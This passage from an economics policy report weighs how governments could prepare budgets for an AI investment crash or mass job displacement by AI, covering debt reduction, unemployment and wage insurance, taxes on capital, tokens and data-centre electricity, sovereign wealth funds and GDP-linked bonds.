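| Link a fifth of the debt to GDP | Saves 0.8 in the crisis year | Costs 0.4 a year | See previous columns | Many years | About 0.2 a year |

### Lower debt before the shock

Reducing debt in good years leaves governments more room to respond in a crisis. Acting early also reduces the extra interest that worried lenders demand, according to the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (2026). Romer and Romer give similar advice.

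In February 2026, IMF staff said the United States needed budget changes worth about 4% of GDP to put its debt ratio on a declining path (EconoTimes, *IMF Staff Urges U.S. Fiscal Changes Equal to 4% of GDP*, 2026). That is $1.3 trillion a year, nearly a quarter of federal revenue. If Congress phased the changes in evenly over ten years, debt would be 2.4 points of GDP lower after three years than without them, and 22 points lower after ten, ignoring interest. Starting now would therefore do little to help a government facing a crash in 2028, unless lenders trusted the plan enough to charge less interest straight away.

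The usual objection to reducing deficits is that spending cuts and tax rises slow growth. Suppose debt is steady at 100% of GDP, the government cuts spending by 1% of GDP, and output falls by the same amount. Lost revenue and higher benefit payments offset 0.4 points of the saving. Because GDP is also smaller, the debt ratio rises to 100.4% in the first year before falling to 99.8% in the second. The objection is weaker in late 2026 than it was in the slump after 2008, because inflation is high and the Federal Reserve is trying to slow spending anyway. Smaller deficits would help slow spending and allow lower interest rates.

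The insurance value alone hardly justifies such a large adjustment. By Romer and Romer's linear estimate, lowering debt by 22 points would reduce the fall in output after severe financial distress by about 2 percentage points. If the chance of such a crisis were one in ten, the expected gain would be only about 0.2% of output for each year of the slump. The better argument for it is that American debt is rising even without a shock, so Congress will have to make most of this adjustment eventually.

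Few governments save in good years. In the 1980s and 1990s, governments ran larger primary surpluses as their debts rose, but the BIS finds that this response had vanished by 2024. Chile, Denmark and Sweden are exceptions, and the BIS links their success more to strong institutions and low initial debt than to having budget rules. In October 2026 most countries were looking at raising spending, Valdes said, according to AsiaOne.

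### Rules that limit private losses

In the earlier estimate for the United States, an AI crash costs 5.3% of GDP in the middle case and 19.1% if losses spread through the financial system. If stricter rules reduced the chance of that spread from 10% to 5%, the expected cost would fall by 0.7% of GDP, or about $220 billion, and the government would not have to set money aside in advance.

The BIS recommends similarly strict rules for all financial firms that pose similar risks, whether they are banks or hedge funds. For example, a minimum haircut of 2% on repos would stop a hedge fund from using them to hold bonds worth more than 50 times its own money.

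Some governments have already acted. Many of the funds behind Britain's 2022 bond crisis are based in Ireland and Luxembourg. Since 2024, both countries have required these funds to hold enough money to survive a rise of three percentage points in bond yields, more than twice the rise of September 2022. EU rules that took effect in April 2026 also limit borrowing by funds that make loans, though existing funds have several years to comply. Most American private credit funds face no such limit.

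Timing matters more for these rules than for most preparation. If regulators suddenly tightened them during a sell-off, funds would have to sell assets to comply, which could cause the crash the rules are meant to prevent. Regulators can immediately demand disclosure of data-centre loans and run stress tests, because neither forces anyone to sell.

Limits on funds would do little about a shock that displaced workers. Stronger banks would help somewhat, since they could absorb more losses on those workers' loans.

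### Paying people quickly and for long enough

Unemployment insurance is the quickest way to support people who lose their jobs to AI, because it already exists and officials do not have to establish why someone was laid off. Its weaknesses, according to Dynan and colleagues, include outdated computer systems and the exclusion of many gig workers.

Weaknesses in state unemployment systems proved costly during the pandemic. Congress added a flat $600 a week to benefits, partly because many state systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's former wage. As a result, some people received more than they had earned at work. The US Government Accountability Office later put fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid. Losing the same share of generous support for 17 million people would cost roughly $80 billion to $110 billion a year. Congress provided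 $2 billion to improve the systems in 2021 but took half of it back in 2023.

Unemployment benefits that last only 26 weeks end too soon for people who have to change occupation. But longer benefits weaken the pressure to find work. In a study that Dynan and colleagues review, Marinescu and Skandalis found that unemployed people search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits run out. Landais, Michaillat and Saez concluded that benefits should be more generous when jobs are scarce. A government can act on both findings by extending benefits automatically when unemployment is high.

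The United States has had a programme of this kind since 1970, but it generally requires a state's unemployment rate to be higher than in the previous two years. After 2008, unemployment stayed high for so long that Congress had to relax this requirement to keep benefits from ending. A displacement shock would cause the same problem. Canada avoids it by basing the length of benefits on the current unemployment rate in each region.

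Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, offered it to those aged 50 or over until the programme's authorisation lapsed in 2022. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, subject to a cap. Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in the short run, and the researchers calculated that the programme paid for itself. An earlier study cited by Dynan and colleagues found little difference in long-run earnings, which eases the concern that wage insurance keeps people in bad jobs.

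If 17 million people who had earned $70,000 took jobs at 20% less, covering half of their lost pay would cost $7,000 each, or about 0.4% of GDP a year for two years. Generous support for the same people while they were out of work would cost 2.3%.

The evidence on training is mixed. Randomised trials found large and lasting gains in earnings from programmes that screen applicants, train them for industries where employers are hiring, and help with problems such as child care. Those trials mostly involved low-wage workers, so the results may not apply to displaced accountants or programmers. A study of the trade programme found that its training raised earnings for most of a decade before the effect faded.

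Training can be worth its cost even if its effect is small. According to The Center Square, Trade Adjustment Assistance received $633.6 million in 2021 and served 107,454 workers, or about $5,900 per worker. A displaced worker on generous support costs the federal government about $59,000 a year, including lost tax, so spending $5,900 on that worker pays off if it gets them back to work a little over five weeks sooner. With modest support, they would have to return about 14 weeks sooner. Serving 17 million people at the same cost per person would take about $100 billion, or 0.3% of GDP.

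Neither wage insurance nor training helps if there are too few jobs. For that situation, Dynan and colleagues consider earlier retirement, shorter working weeks and public jobs, especially in caring for children and older people. Two American job programmes in the 1930s each employed about 3 million people. The same share of today's larger workforce would be about 10 million. Paying 10 million people $42,400 a year would cost 1.3% of GDP, before subtracting the tax they would pay.

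### Taxes that survive a shift to capital

About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour (Ramzanali, 2026). *34 Ways to Tax AI*, the source of that figure, lists options ranging from charges on data centres' water to taxes on wealth. Five large technology companies received federal tax breaks worth $75 billion in 2025, or 0.2% of GDP. Ending these breaks would raise less than that over time, because some of them, such as faster write-offs for equipment, mostly delay tax instead of cancelling it.

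Dynan and colleagues examine higher taxes on company profits and capital gains, including an end to the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited. The CBO estimates that each extra percentage point of company tax raises roughly $14 billion a year, so raising the rate from 21% to 28% would bring in about 0.3% of GDP. The increase would bring in more if AI raised profits, but it would also discourage investment and encourage companies to report profits abroad.

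Higher capital taxes would make it harder to pay for the response to a crash if the government had already spent the extra revenue, because capital-gains receipts fall steeply when share prices fall. A government that relied on these taxes would need to save part of the revenue in boom years.

Taxes on consumption bring in steadier revenue. A value-added tax (VAT) is a sales tax that firms pay at each stage of production, with a credit for the tax their suppliers have paid. The United States is the only OECD member without one. A 5% VAT with few exemptions would raise about 1% of GDP a year. In the middle case for an AI crash, household consumption falls by about 3%, and VAT revenue would fall by about the same percentage.

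A VAT also taxes AI fortunes that owners have already made, but only the part they spend rather than reinvest. It would raise prices once, which is awkward when inflation is already high. It would also burden people who had lost their jobs, unless the government exempted a basic amount of spending or compensated them.

### Taxing AI use

AI models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies often charge by the token. A token tax adds a percentage to that charge, and in the version Irwin and colleagues propose, the AI company would owe it to the government. A country could tax AI use by customers within its borders, even if the model ran abroad. This would help countries such as India and the Philippines, which have few AI profits of their own to tax.

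However, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so a company that replaced its call-centre staff with AI would not pay. If the tax did cover business use, and employers paid AI companies half of the wages they saved by displacing 17 million workers, a 10% rate would raise about $60 billion, a fifth of the income and payroll tax lost on those wages. Replacing all the lost tax would take a 48% rate, which would give companies a strong reason to avoid the new tax.

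A company could avoid a tax on tokens by under-reporting them or by including AI in a general software subscription with no separate price. Customers could also avoid it by downloading an open model and running it on their own computers, a problem that Irwin and colleagues leave for further research. To catch false reports, Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies check the number of tokens, apply an average figure if the check failed, and inspect the model itself as a last resort. But the largest cloud companies also own AI models or shares in AI laboratories, so they would often be checking themselves or their own investments.

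Electricity is easier to measure, because data centres already have meters. Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They warn that companies may move computing to places with lower taxes, and that meters cannot distinguish AI from other computing. South Korea's earlier "robot tax" was really a cut in a tax credit for investment in automation.

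Congress has considered several proposals but passed none. *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (Roll Call, 2026) describes plans to tax tokens and data centres' energy. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a later House bill that would use a token tax to pay for jobs in construction, child care and elder care as automation spreads. Tax bills have a practical advantage because the Senate can pass them by simple majority under its budget rules.

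### Owning part of the AI companies

A government could also collect AI profits as a shareholder, through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Dynan and colleagues point out that companies reduce their taxable profits to leave more for shareholders, so a state that owns shares benefits from the same tax avoidance that reduces its revenue. A later government would also find it harder to give up shares than to cut a tax rate.

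The table assumes a fund worth 10% of GDP, or $3.2 trillion, invested entirely in shares of AI companies. Those shares would lose value in a crash, just when the government needed money.

| Case | Change in AI shares | Value of the fund | Cost the government faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash (middle case) | −50% | 5% of GDP | 5.3% of GDP over four years |
| Displacement of 17 million workers | +100% | 20% of GDP | 3.1% of GDP a year with generous support |
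| Both: AI succeeds, investors lose | −50% | 5% of GDP | Both of the above |

In the displacement case, the government could spend 4% of the fund each year, or 0.8% of GDP, which would cover about a quarter of the cost. In the crash, the fund's loss would nearly double the cost. If the government had borrowed to buy the shares, it would still owe the money. The last case is the worst, because workers lose their jobs to AI while the fund meant to pay them has shrunk.

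A fund that held shares in all industries around the world would lose less in an AI crash than one concentrated in AI companies, and would gain from companies that use AI as well as those that sell it. Norway's fund invests only abroad, so its value depends less on the Norwegian economy, whereas South Korea's new technology fund invests at home. For the Philippines, shares in foreign AI companies would be a hedge, since they would probably rise if AI replaced the country's call-centre workers.

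Many AI companies are not listed on a stock exchange, so a fund restricted to listed shares would miss some of the gains. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would solve this with a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, paid in shares to a new fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). For every trillion dollars of company value, the fund would receive shares worth 1.6% of GDP, and spending 4% of their value a year would provide about 0.06% of GDP. The government would pay nothing for the shares, but investors might invest less if they feared another such tax.

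The United States has taken two much smaller steps. In 2025 the government acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel, and Congress created investment accounts with $1,000 for every child born from 2025 to 2028. The accounts hold American index funds and cost the government roughly 0.01% of GDP a year. They give families a small share of any AI boom, but the money is meant for the children's adulthood, so it would not help parents who lost their jobs.

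### Debt that costs less in a bad year

Some bonds pay more interest when GDP grows quickly and less when it shrinks. Suppose government debt is 100% of GDP and a fifth of it is in these bonds, with an interest rate one percentage point above the growth rate. If growth falls from 4% to zero in a crisis, the government saves 0.8% of GDP in interest that year. If investors ask for an extra percentage point of interest because the bonds are unfamiliar, the protection costs 0.2% of GDP a year.

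GDP-linked debt would work badly in a displacement shock. If AI raised growth from 4% to 6%, the government would pay an extra 0.4% of GDP a year, even as its revenue from wage taxes fell. Bonds linked to total wages would suit both shocks better, but investors have even less experience with them.

Argentina, Greece and Ukraine issued GDP-linked securities when they restructured their debts. Argentina's securities led to a dispute over how the country had measured growth, and in 2023 a London court ordered it to pay about €1.3 billion. In 2020, Italy sold households bonds with a bonus of 1% to 3%, depending on GDP growth. No large rich country has made such bonds a major part of its debt.

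Governments can also borrow for longer. If the United States replaced short-term debt worth 15% of GDP with ten-year bonds, it would pay about one percentage point more interest on that debt at December 2026 rates, or 0.15% of GDP a year. In return, it would have much less debt to refinance in a panic and would be safer if a displacement shock raised real interest rates. But if a deep crash lowered short-term rates by four percentage points, it would miss out on savings of 0.6% of GDP a year. The BIS adds that long bonds expose the banks and funds that hold them to larger losses when yields rise, as happened in Britain in 2022. So far, the United States has moved towards shorter-term debt instead.

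### Laws that pair emergency spending with repayment

A government can reassure lenders by deciding, when it approves emergency spending, how it will repay the borrowing. Repaying the middle case's 5.3% of GDP over 20 years would take less than 0.3% of GDP a year if the interest rate equaled the growth rate.

Germany's constitution requires a repayment plan for emergency borrowing, and Swiss law normally allows six years to make up for extraordinary spending. After the pandemic, Germany moved the start of repayment from 2023 to 2028, and Switzerland extended its deadline to 2035. An American law from 2010 requires automatic cuts when new tax and benefit laws increase the deficit, but Congress has repeatedly cancelled them.

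These laws are still worth having, because they force a government that delays repayment to do so openly. They suit a crash better than a displacement shock, in which spending may have no clear end. For a displacement shock, parliament could instead set a tax that rises automatically if support for displaced workers lasts more than a few years.

### Acting now or waiting

A government that waits can design its response for the problems that actually appear. ITIF, for example, opposes changing the tax base in advance. But Dynan and colleagues point to the rise in Chinese imports in the 2000s, when much of the American policy debate began only after the damage to workers and towns was deeply entrenched. They also warn that if AI makes a small group of owners much richer, those owners may become powerful enough to block higher taxes later.

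Valdes argues that waiting to address public debt is dangerous because "tipping points are unknown" (Morningstar, *IMF Urges Major Economies to Consolidate Budgets, Before Markets Force Them To*, 2026). This uncertainty is a good reason to start reducing deficits, but it also makes it hard to say how quickly.

Governments would also have different amounts of time to respond to the two shocks. A crash can happen within weeks, so limits on funds and changes to the maturity of public debt are useful only if governments make them beforehand. Mass displacement would probably take years, so a government could wait to choose a new tax on capital or AI use, provided it had already drafted the law and collected the data. Work on benefit systems would have to start earlier, because states may need years to replace their computers.

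Dynan and colleagues suggest starting some programmes on a small scale now, or passing laws that take effect when the data cross a threshold. Help for displaced workers could begin if unemployment stayed high. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs would be a better trigger, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking. They also suggest that the government could start buying company shares once capital's share of income passed a set level. By then share prices would probably have risen, so the government would pay more for the same future profits.

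Douglas Elmendorf, one of the paper's three economists and a former head of the CBO, would prioritize training and job placement. He told The Center Square that Congress should revive Trade Adjustment Assistance and open it to people who lose their jobs for any reason. He said efforts to establish why someone lost a job are "generally not very successful". He saw no sign that Congress was dealing with AI's effects on the budget.

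Better benefit systems and help with finding new work would be useful in a crash, a displacement shock or both at once. They would also help in an ordinary recession, so little of the money would be wasted if AI caused no shock. Gradually reducing deficits would also help in every case, and a 5% VAT could provide a quarter of the adjustment that the IMF wants from the United States. But Trade Adjustment Assistance remains closed to newly displaced workers, the United States has no VAT, and the IMF projected in April that the US deficit would grow from 6.8% of GDP in 2025 to 7.5% in 2026.
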